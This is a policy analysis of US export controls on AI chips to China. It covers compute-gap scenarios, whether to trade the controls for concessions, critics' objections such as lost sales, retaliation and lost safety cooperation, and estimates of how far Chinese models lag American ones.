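*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group dated 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would change the gap in compute. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud providers. Under robust enforcement, the government would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

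| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production disappoints | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Comparing the two rows gives a rough measure of what American access is worth to China. If the American total is the same under both policies, Chinese firms have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the transactional policy as under robust enforcement if China's own production disappoints, and 1.7 times as much if it grows strongly. Whether American leverage declines therefore depends largely on China's chip production. Under robust enforcement, the gap keeps widening after 2027 if that production disappoints and shrinks by more than half if it grows strongly.

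The transactional policy would give the United States a large threat to use against China. Chinese companies that run their services on American clouds would suffer at once if the US government closed their accounts. Rhodium attributes this bet on dependence to Huang and other opponents of tighter controls, who think that restrictions speed up China's drive for self-reliance. The bet is weaker if China refuses to become dependent, and its regulator's warnings against Nvidia chips suggest that it is trying to avoid dependence. Rhodium also judged in its earlier *Back to the Future* that keeping China dependent on American technology does not fit Beijing's aim of shedding such dependencies.

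If the United States enforced its controls robustly, it would have less left to threaten but much more to offer. It could make that offer only if it were prepared to relax controls it had just described as vital, and Congress might not let it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect more legislation on chips. A president can withdraw a regulation quickly but would need Congress to repeal a law. Putting a control into law would therefore make a threat to keep it more convincing, but a promise to lift it less convincing.

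Rhodium thinks the United States will most likely take a muddled middle path, committing to neither policy because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House keeps changing. China would doubt both American threats and American offers. The controls would hurt China enough that it would keep building its own industry to replace American chips, but it would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for looser controls.

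A rival will concede little for relief from chip controls if it can smuggle the chips, so a government that wants to trade access for concessions has almost as much reason to catch smugglers as one that wants to deny access. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Rhodium treats stopping such leaks as a condition for any coherent policy, including a transactional one.

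### Whether to trade the controls at all

Supporters of strict controls say the controls are worth more than anything China would offer in exchange. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If Chhabra (2025) is right, the controls are worth more to the United States than to China, like the one in the example, and no purchase of farm goods could make up for giving them up. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of claiming to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

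Trading some controls for commercial gains may also weaken the rest. Lawfare's podcast raises the possibility that it could harm the international coalition that restricts China's access to chips. Allies that give up sales for security have less reason to do so once Washington accepts a 15 percent payment instead. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that deal-making has left the United States without a coherent strategy for technology competition, which makes it harder for companies to plan their research.

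Other writers see little value in leverage unless it is used. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to pace AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten to throttle China as a way to encourage a mutual deal. The threat can work only if China believes a deal would spare it the throttling, and the United States could not promise that if it meant to keep every control for good.

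The disagreement is partly about what the United States should accept in return for giving up a control. Trading a control for soybean purchases loses its security value, because the purchases don't make a Chinese AI program slower or safer. A limit on dangerous AI development could provide some of the same security as the control, and perhaps more, because it would directly reduce the risk from Chinese AI. Goldstein and Salib's approach is therefore compatible with much of the objection to commercial deals.

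A deal to limit AI is also much harder to carry out than a deal on soybeans, because American officials can count soybean shipments but neither side can yet count hidden training runs with the same confidence. Until both sides can verify limits on AI, the safest trade is a small one that the United States can reverse, such as a few months of rented compute in return for access by inspectors.

### Whether a weaker country would accept a freeze

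Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That makes the plan easier to accept in the United States, but China could see it as a proposal to make its inferiority permanent.

Whether China would accept a freeze depends on what it expects without one. Suppose the two countries agreed in 2027 to hold the US lead in compute at Rhodium's ratio of 12 to 1. If Chinese leaders expected disappointing chip production to widen the ratio to 17 to 1 by 2030, the freeze would be an improvement. Leaders who expected strong growth to narrow it to 5 to 1 would refuse, because they would give up more than half the compute they could otherwise have had relative to the United States.

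Their public confidence is partly a bargaining position, but it has some basis. The experts whom Tao quotes in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, say that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already replace the H200 for running many finished models. One concedes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, and that China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. If they are right, China needs American compute more for training new models than for running existing ones, so the offer of training compute would provide the most leverage.

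A follower has much more reason to accept a ceiling on capability than a pause, because a ceiling lets it catch up. Suppose the leader's capability is 100, the follower's is 60, and each normally gains 20 points a year. If both pause for two years, the gap stays at 40. If they instead agree not to exceed 110, the leader has to stop after six months, while the follower can keep going and draw level after two and a half years. The common limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed for companies would work like this ceiling if China joined. The leader would give up its lead in capability, but if it kept its advantage in compute, it could pull ahead again as soon as the agreement ended, so China would probably ask for chips too.

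A country might even accept permanent inferiority if it feared the leader's next advance more than it valued its own chance of catching up. Michael Mazarr of RAND sees little sign of that fear so far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that most reports say Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. The experts also consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model. If China's leaders agree, a freeze at the frontier would hurt China less than Americans might suppose, and China would have less reason to make concessions to get the controls eased.

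## The case that slowing a rival costs more than it returns

Critics of the American effort to slow China think its drawbacks outweigh the extra months it gains, but for different reasons. Jensen Huang wants Nvidia to keep selling in China because he believes the United States gains influence when Chinese developers build on American chips. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst writing in The Cairo Review, thinks the controls raise the risk of conflict and block international work on AI safety. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that frontier AI will spread whatever Washington does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, objects less to export controls than to racing for superintelligence, which it argues could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control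 over AI.

Huang wants the United States to win the contest with China, while Rendall and colleagues would prefer that the two countries not compete at all. A good reply to one of these critics may therefore not answer another.

### Lost sales and lost research

Export controls cost American companies sales that could have paid for research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls (quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By October 2025 he was putting the share at zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). Triolo puts the cost of disruption across the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects research budgets to suffer for a decade.

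Lost sales slow the leader only if companies cut important research as a result. Triolo lists nine affected companies but no project they cancelled. Nvidia, at least, does not look short of money. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, report that its revenue rose 103 percent in the quarter to October 2026. Revenue might have risen faster without the controls, but a company that can sell every chip it makes loses little by selling to an American customer instead of a Chinese one, and those chips then add to American compute.

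Even a large loss of sales leads to a much smaller cut in research spending. If a company spends a tenth of its revenue on research, losing $20 billion of sales takes $2 billion from the research budget. A government that valued the delay could replace that money. The objection that lost sales reduce research is probably stronger for companies that sell chip-making tools, which would struggle to find another customer as large as China's chip industry.

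Huang also worries about software. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, according to Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026). Models tuned for Huawei chips give users a reason to buy those chips, so demand for Chinese hardware could spread abroad with Chinese models. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026) adds that Huang estimates China makes up about 40 percent of the world's technology industry and cites the collapse of American telecom exports as a warning.

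Patel answered that Tesla and Apple had sold cars and phones in China without locking anyone in. Huang replied that computing is different, according to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026). He cited x86 and ARM, processor designs that customers have stayed with for decades, largely because so much software runs on them.

Huang's claim depends on Chinese developers staying with Nvidia even when their government tells them to leave. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that it also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia's hold on developers apparently worried Beijing but did not stop it from pushing them away.

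Huang has a financial interest in the question. Zvi Mowshowitz calls him an unreliable narrator in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and he has become more cautious in making it. When he defends licensed sales, he now adds that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*).

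### An incentive to replace American suppliers

A company that can't buy American chips has a reason to help build a Chinese alternative. Milton Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is creating the rival it fears. Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and suggest that the controls may have sped this up.

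China's progress counts against the controls only if it was faster than it would have been without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different AI models. Chinese open models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. This is good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but users care about price as well as capability, and the figures can't show how far China would have come with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

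China also wanted to make its own chips long before the controls of 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. The $47 billion fund that Milton Mueller mentions, launched in May 2024, is the third. Much of the spending that critics attribute to the controls would therefore probably have happened anyway.

This reply is strong for the Chinese government but weaker for Chinese companies, which mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the November 2026 rule on remote access would turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority. Huang similarly warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing can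 protect Huawei's market itself, and its treatment of the H200 suggests it would do so even if Washington lifted every restriction.

The near-term harm to China is easier to see. Foreign data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. After the November rule, Tencent's president said its next Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. How much of the foreign compute Chinese chipmakers can replace has to be judged from the record of the controls.

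Graylin and Rosenwasser have better evidence against controls on models. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its two best models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of such restrictions. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order helped it market the model, not build it. The order harmed the leader more directly, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and a ban on foreign nationals can lock engineers out of their own models. A chip control aimed at one country avoids this problem.

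### Retaliation

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. Graylin and Rosenwasser say China does roughly 90 percent of rare-earth refining. Triolo expects stoppages at electric-car plants in the short term, followed by the expense of building new supply chains outside China.

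China's threat to withhold rare earths helped it win the suspension of the affiliates rule in October 2025. It is harder to say how much of the damage AI controls caused. China's rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 came just after a large increase in American tariffs, and a critic would need to show that China would not have imposed them if the United States had kept selling it chips. Such restrictions may also cost a lot of money without delaying AI development much, since a stoppage at a car factory harms the economy but does little to slow an AI laboratory.

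Supporters of controls can also reply that if Washington drops a control whenever China withholds minerals, China will have a strong reason to withhold them again. On this view, the United States should find other suppliers instead. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, the threat of retaliation limits how much pressure the United States can apply.

### Lost cooperation on safety

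Triolo argues that nobody can set worldwide rules for AI safety without China's government and companies, and that American policy keeps them away. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company came to a 2025 meeting in Singapore on priorities for safety research.

Triolo describes no case in which China offered a safety measure and then withdrew it because of the chip controls. Such a case would be stronger evidence, and one of his own experiences suggests the opposite. In February 2025, more than two years after the main controls began, he attended a meeting in Paris where China introduced its own AI safety institute. The AI Dialogue and incident hotline of 2026 also came while controls were in force.

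Rendall and colleagues suggest that some cooperation can survive rivalry because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even as it restricted sales of advanced computers. The leading state in AI could likewise publish an alignment method while refusing to sell chips.

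How much this objection matters depends on what cooperation would achieve. If joint research would save the leader six months of safety work, a control that prevents that research must add more than six months to the lead to leave the leader better off. A hotline saves much less work, so its loss would be easier to make up for.

### A signal of hostility

Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing to superintelligence now, but might start if American behaviour convinced it that a race was under way. They note that neither country has adopted the level of secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a country seeking the best possible AI above all else would not discourage its companies from buying the H200, which outperformed the domestic chips available to them.

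Another explanation for that decision is that a government that expects to lose access to American chips again may accept weaker ones now to become independent sooner. The evidence of Chinese restraint also weakens the claim that controls provoke a race. If China is still not racing after four years of chip controls, the controls have not yet had that effect. Triolo disagrees about whether a race has begun, describing the arms race as a self-fulfilling prophecy that already appears to be coming true.

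The most useful evidence would be Chinese officials citing American controls as the reason for a decision to increase AI spending or relax safety rules. China's record on safety rules is inconsistent with a reckless race. The government requires a security assessment before a company releases a public AI service, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

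For a control to backfire, the hostile signal it sends must also have a larger effect than the control itself. If a control doubles the price of compute for a rival, alarm must make the rival more than double its budget. Extra money also buys little while supply is short. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and an analyst told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

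Governments can make a control less offensive to a rival by changing how they present it. Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins expresses rivalry more clearly than a licensing rule does. A government could justify the same rule on narrow security grounds and offer talks alongside it. Sabotage would be much harder to explain innocently, and the prospect of it may change a rival's plans before any attack takes place.

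### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose a strategy that doesn't depend on slowing anyone. They argue that the belief in an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its options open afterwards.

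The strategy draws on the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear forces to survive an attack and strike back. For AI, this means making the country's AI industry hard to disable and being ready to counter new military uses of AI as they appear. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, describes a plan to disperse and harden infrastructure, protect key staff, and create one new body to develop countermeasures quickly and another to gather intelligence on foreign AI.

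Michael Mazarr proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but he would add a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI program. He would also keep investing in AI so that the United States does not fall decisively behind.

Resilience helps a country whether it is ahead or behind, and it limits what a rival can gain from sabotage. Another RAND paper, which divides the competition over AI into five races, suggests that managing AI risks well could also help a country that loses the sprint to powerful AI. If accidents become common, the country that copes with them best may pull ahead.

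A government that chose Rideout over controls would lose whatever benefits the controls provided, including extra months for safety work and restrictions it could trade for a limit on Chinese AI. It would also be betting that it could survive being second. The anonymous review identifies this as the main weakness, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. In an intelligence explosion, a rival could invent new weapons faster than a country with weaker AI could find countermeasures, even if that country had protected its data centres well.

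The review also challenges the claim that Rideout has relatively small downsides. Spreading compute across protected sites could slow research. A 5 percent slowdown would delay a program two years from AGI by five to six weeks. That delay seems modest in exchange for protection against sabotage, but the actual slowdown could be much larger. Beijing might also mistake hardened data centres for preparation to race ahead, and see a defensive strategy as hostile.

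Rideout is largely compatible with keeping chip controls. A government that kept them while preparing for a rival's success would have to decide whether each control was still worth its costs once the country was better prepared.

### Adding up the costs

A fair verdict has to compare the delay with its costs on the same scale. In months,

change in the lead = time the rival loses − time the leader loses − time the rival later wins back.

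A delay measured as the difference between two arrival dates already includes any ground the rival has regained by then, so subtracting that ground again would count it twice. The net return also depends on which capability matters. Suppose a control starting in 2027 cuts a rival's pace to three-quarters of normal for four years. By 2031 the rival has built a better supply chain than it would otherwise have had, and from then on it moves a quarter faster than normal. The control also sets the leader back three months through lost sales and retaliation.

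| When the rival would have reached the capability | Effect on the rival | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4 months late | +1 month |
| 2030 | 12 months late | +9 months |
| 2032 | 7 months late | +4 months |
| 2035 | On time | −3 months |
| 2037 | 5 months early | −8 months |

In this example, the control is most valuable if the decisive capability would have arrived around 2030, and harmful if it would have arrived after the mid-2030s. People who agree about the control's effects can therefore disagree about whether to use it. Amodei, who wants to ban sales of both powerful chips and chip-making tools, expects dangerous AI soon. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect success to depend on how widely a country uses AI, which makes the later years more important. Triolo raises a problem at the top of the table. He writes that some supporters of controls now admit a clear American advantage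 could take a decade to appear, and he expects the world to be close to AGI or past it by then.

A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese factories more customers, while a ban on selling chip-making tools limits what those factories can produce. The worst combination for the United States would be to ban the chips but keep selling the tools, because China would then have both the incentive and the means to replace the chips it had lost.

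Some costs of slowing a rival can't be measured in months of lead. A longer lead that reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars in lost trade. But if the measure that secured it also raised the chance of an equally destructive war by three points, it would do more harm than good even if it cost no money. The answer may depend more on these risks than on Nvidia's sales, but neither side has estimated them precisely enough to settle the matter.

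## How far US chip controls have delayed Chinese AI

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so Chinese AI is the best real test of a measure short of war against a determined rival. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. This lag doesn't show how long the controls have delayed China, because China trailed before they began and its companies have found many ways around them. Supporters of the controls still cite the lag as evidence that they work, and critics cite its small size as evidence that they don't.

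### Four years of rules and loopholes

Each new rule mostly closed a gap left by the previous one. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts".

| Date | What Washington did | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly |
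| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20, and smuggling and overseas rental continued |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chip-making tools | Stocks that Chinese companies had already bought |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
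| April 2025 to January 2026 | Blocked the H20, allowed it again, then began to license the H200 | Licensed sales, smuggling and rental |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access, and sales to five more countries | Small leases, and data centres inside the United States |

Gaps in the early controls helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which the first rule had allowed. V3 was the base for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. When the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, Chinese developers turned more to renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which was legal.

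The November 2026 rule is meant to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power. It requires a licence for any data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, and it counts linked data centres as one. Existing sites have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

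A Chinese company can apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which is enough to run models but awkward for training a large one. Nanos and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Enforcement has been weak too. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and put off blacklisting it for months. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies only in late November 2026. The four years of controls have therefore restricted Chinese access to American compute much less than full enforcement would have.

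### How many months behind

The usual way to measure the lag is to score a new Chinese model on many tests and find out when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI combines the tests into a single capability index. Using models released up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method, borrowed from school testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

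1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

One published scale rates AI models using the scores that best fit their results, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

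Two later Chinese models came closer to the US frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in front-end coding tests and prompted the Axios article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the independent analyst scaling01, estimated K3's score on Epoch's index from early results and found a lag of four to five months.

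| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4 to 5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1 to 2 months |

The lag seems to have shortened during 2026, but the estimates come from different tests, and each later estimate is based on a single model.

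Several forecasters now expect the gap to grow again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek researchers, in internal discussions in October, put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could reach nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. That estimate predates the November rule and concerns distillation, not chips. Later coverage, such as Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, attributed the nine months to export controls as well. CNBC, quoted by Tao, expects tighter chip access and limits on distillation to widen the gap through 2027 but doesn't say by how many months.

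The analyst scaling01 also estimates about nine months, but as the time Moonshot or Z.ai would take, on their current trends, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview after its release in April 2026. This lag, measured forward from the leader's newest model, is longer than the backward-looking lag in the table whenever the follower is improving more slowly than the leader did over the same stretch.

### Why the figure can mislead

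The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Both scored 96 on a public mathematics contest from 2024, which is too easy for good models to show how far apart they are.

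Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. Neither figure shows how long China would need to catch up, because a few percentage points could take a month to gain on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

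Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for models of all ages, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Indices like Epoch's reduce this problem by accounting for each test's difficulty, but they still have a wide margin of error. The 90 percent range for K3's estimated score spans more than four points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the range equals almost four months of frontier progress.

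The lag also differs by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, found that K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the leading American models succeeded in about 20. Which lag matters depends on the use, and a government worried about cyberattacks would take little comfort from one measured on web design.

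Unreleased models make the true lag longer than it looks. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outsiders did. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the lag. Tests can also overstate the lag, because testers may not know how to get the best out of a foreign model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, though it publishes its methods.

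Distillation shortens the lag but doesn't give the follower the leader's ability to advance alone. Chinese companies have made faster measured progress than American ones since autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. The analyst scaling01 suspects that distillation explains part of this, but notes that catching up is easier than breaking new ground and that developers can train for popular tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why K3 is so uneven. American safeguards block many hacking requests, so there are presumably fewer good answers to copy.

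The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI (2026) found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would have been a seven-month lag. The open-weight models may therefore have gained little ground on the index even though their lag in months had nearly halved, because the frontier was moving faster. K3 later narrowed the gap in points too, scoring about 4.5 below Anthropic's Fable 5.

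### Where Chinese companies get their compute

A researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) estimates that about 70 percent of the world's AI compute is American and 10 percent Chinese. The researcher also estimates that the compute inside China comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported foreign chips, and smuggled chips.

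Chinese companies rent about 30 percent of their compute abroad. If smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips each supply a third of the rest, each provides about 23 percent of the total, and smuggling and foreign rental together provide a little over half. Rhodium's scenarios roughly agree. In them, strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12, which implies that smuggling, remote access and H200 sales provide about half of China's compute. Most of what the controls were supposed to prevent was therefore still happening in 2026.

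Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is about 750,000 to a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

Some of the evidence Nanos and colleagues use is public. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, because China lists where a server was made and Taiwan lists where the server was sent. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The same trade category includes ordinary servers, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000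 chips, less than a third of their total. The rest of their estimate depends on private data that outsiders can't check.

The timing of the smuggling is also in dispute. The researcher quoted by EconoTimes thinks it peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, while Nanos and colleagues report that the price of servers from Malaysia jumped in 2026. Smugglers may have become better at hiding shipments or switched to fewer, more expensive machines.

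China's own production is growing from a low base. In June 2025 a senior US export-control official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If his estimate and the smuggling estimate are both right, smugglers have brought in several times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips are more powerful. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei's in 2026. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, raised its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million standard-size wafers. Most of those wafers go into ordinary chips, so total capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make.

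### Why the lag is not the delay

The lag has two parts:

observed lag = lag without controls + delay from controls.

Observers can see only China's total lag, not how much of it the controls caused. If the lag is seven months, the controls could account for six of those months or only one. They could even have shortened the lag, in which case China would have been more than seven months behind without them.

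China was behind before the controls had any effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule, and no Chinese company had anything comparable. The controls therefore can't have caused the American lead at the start of Epoch's record.

Companies with unrestricted access to chips fall behind too. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek's R1, from four months earlier, scored 139. Google designs its own chips and has enormous data centres, yet scaling01 found it behind the best Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. Differences in talent, money and management can easily produce a lag of a few months without any export controls.

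A rough estimate of the delay starts from how much more compute China would have had without the controls. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, so k times as much compute gives a lead of between 12 × log₁₀(k) and 24 × log₁₀(k) months.

| China's compute without controls, as a multiple of what it has | Delay from controls | Where China would be without them, if it now trails by 7 months |
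|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1 to 2 months | 5 to 6 months behind |
| 2 times | 4 to 7 months | Up to 3 months behind |
| 3 times | 6 to 11 months | Between 1 month behind and 4 months ahead |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it requires China to have caught up with the United States, or overtaken it, in four years, after starting well behind and with companies that had less money to spend. The top row is possible if Chinese companies could smuggle or rent most of the chips they wanted, but rising prices for restricted chips inside China and waits of more than a year for the latest domestic ones show that the shortage is real. The answer probably lies between the first two rows.

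The rule of thumb may also exaggerate the effect of compute on a follower. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times that. By the rule, a 16-fold disadvantage should put a developer 14 to 29 months behind. But K2 Thinking scored 145, a level that American models had reached about seven months earlier. It also scored about 19 points higher than the original GPT-4, with a fifth of the training compute. Chinese companies apparently made up much of the difference with better methods and distillation, so losing half their compute might delay them by less than the four to seven months in the table.

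Moonshot, a Chinese company under US chip restrictions, came within months of the frontier with Kimi K3. According to Parekh, most of Moonshot's Nvidia compute came from data centres outside China, and it played a vital role in training the model. K3 is therefore better evidence that the controls leaked than that a Chinese company can do without American chips, though a critic might cite it as proof that the controls don't work. It is little evidence of how far behind Moonshot would be if it had to train on Huawei chips.

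### What the November rule could reveal

Chinese companies' reaction to the November rule is the most direct evidence so far that a shortage of compute is holding them back. Tencent has delayed its next model, and Z.ai has delayed a release. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips and doesn't expect its cloud business to return to its previous growth rate until 2028. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is hard to explain why several companies changed their plans at once except by the rule, though any one of them might be blaming Washington for a delay that has other causes.

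None of these companies has said how many months it will lose. Tencent and Alibaba are also not the closest to the frontier, so a delay to their models may not delay the best Chinese model by the same amount.

Comparing companies could measure the effect better. Moonshot depended on rented Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek has already used Huawei chips for some of its work. American companies have been cracking down on distillation since September, but that affects both companies. Suppose both trail the frontier by five months when the rule takes effect, and a year later Moonshot trails by nine and DeepSeek by six. Moonshot's extra three-month delay would be a rough estimate of the rule's effect on a company that relied on renting. If DeepSeek had also lost rented chips, that figure would underestimate the rule's total effect.

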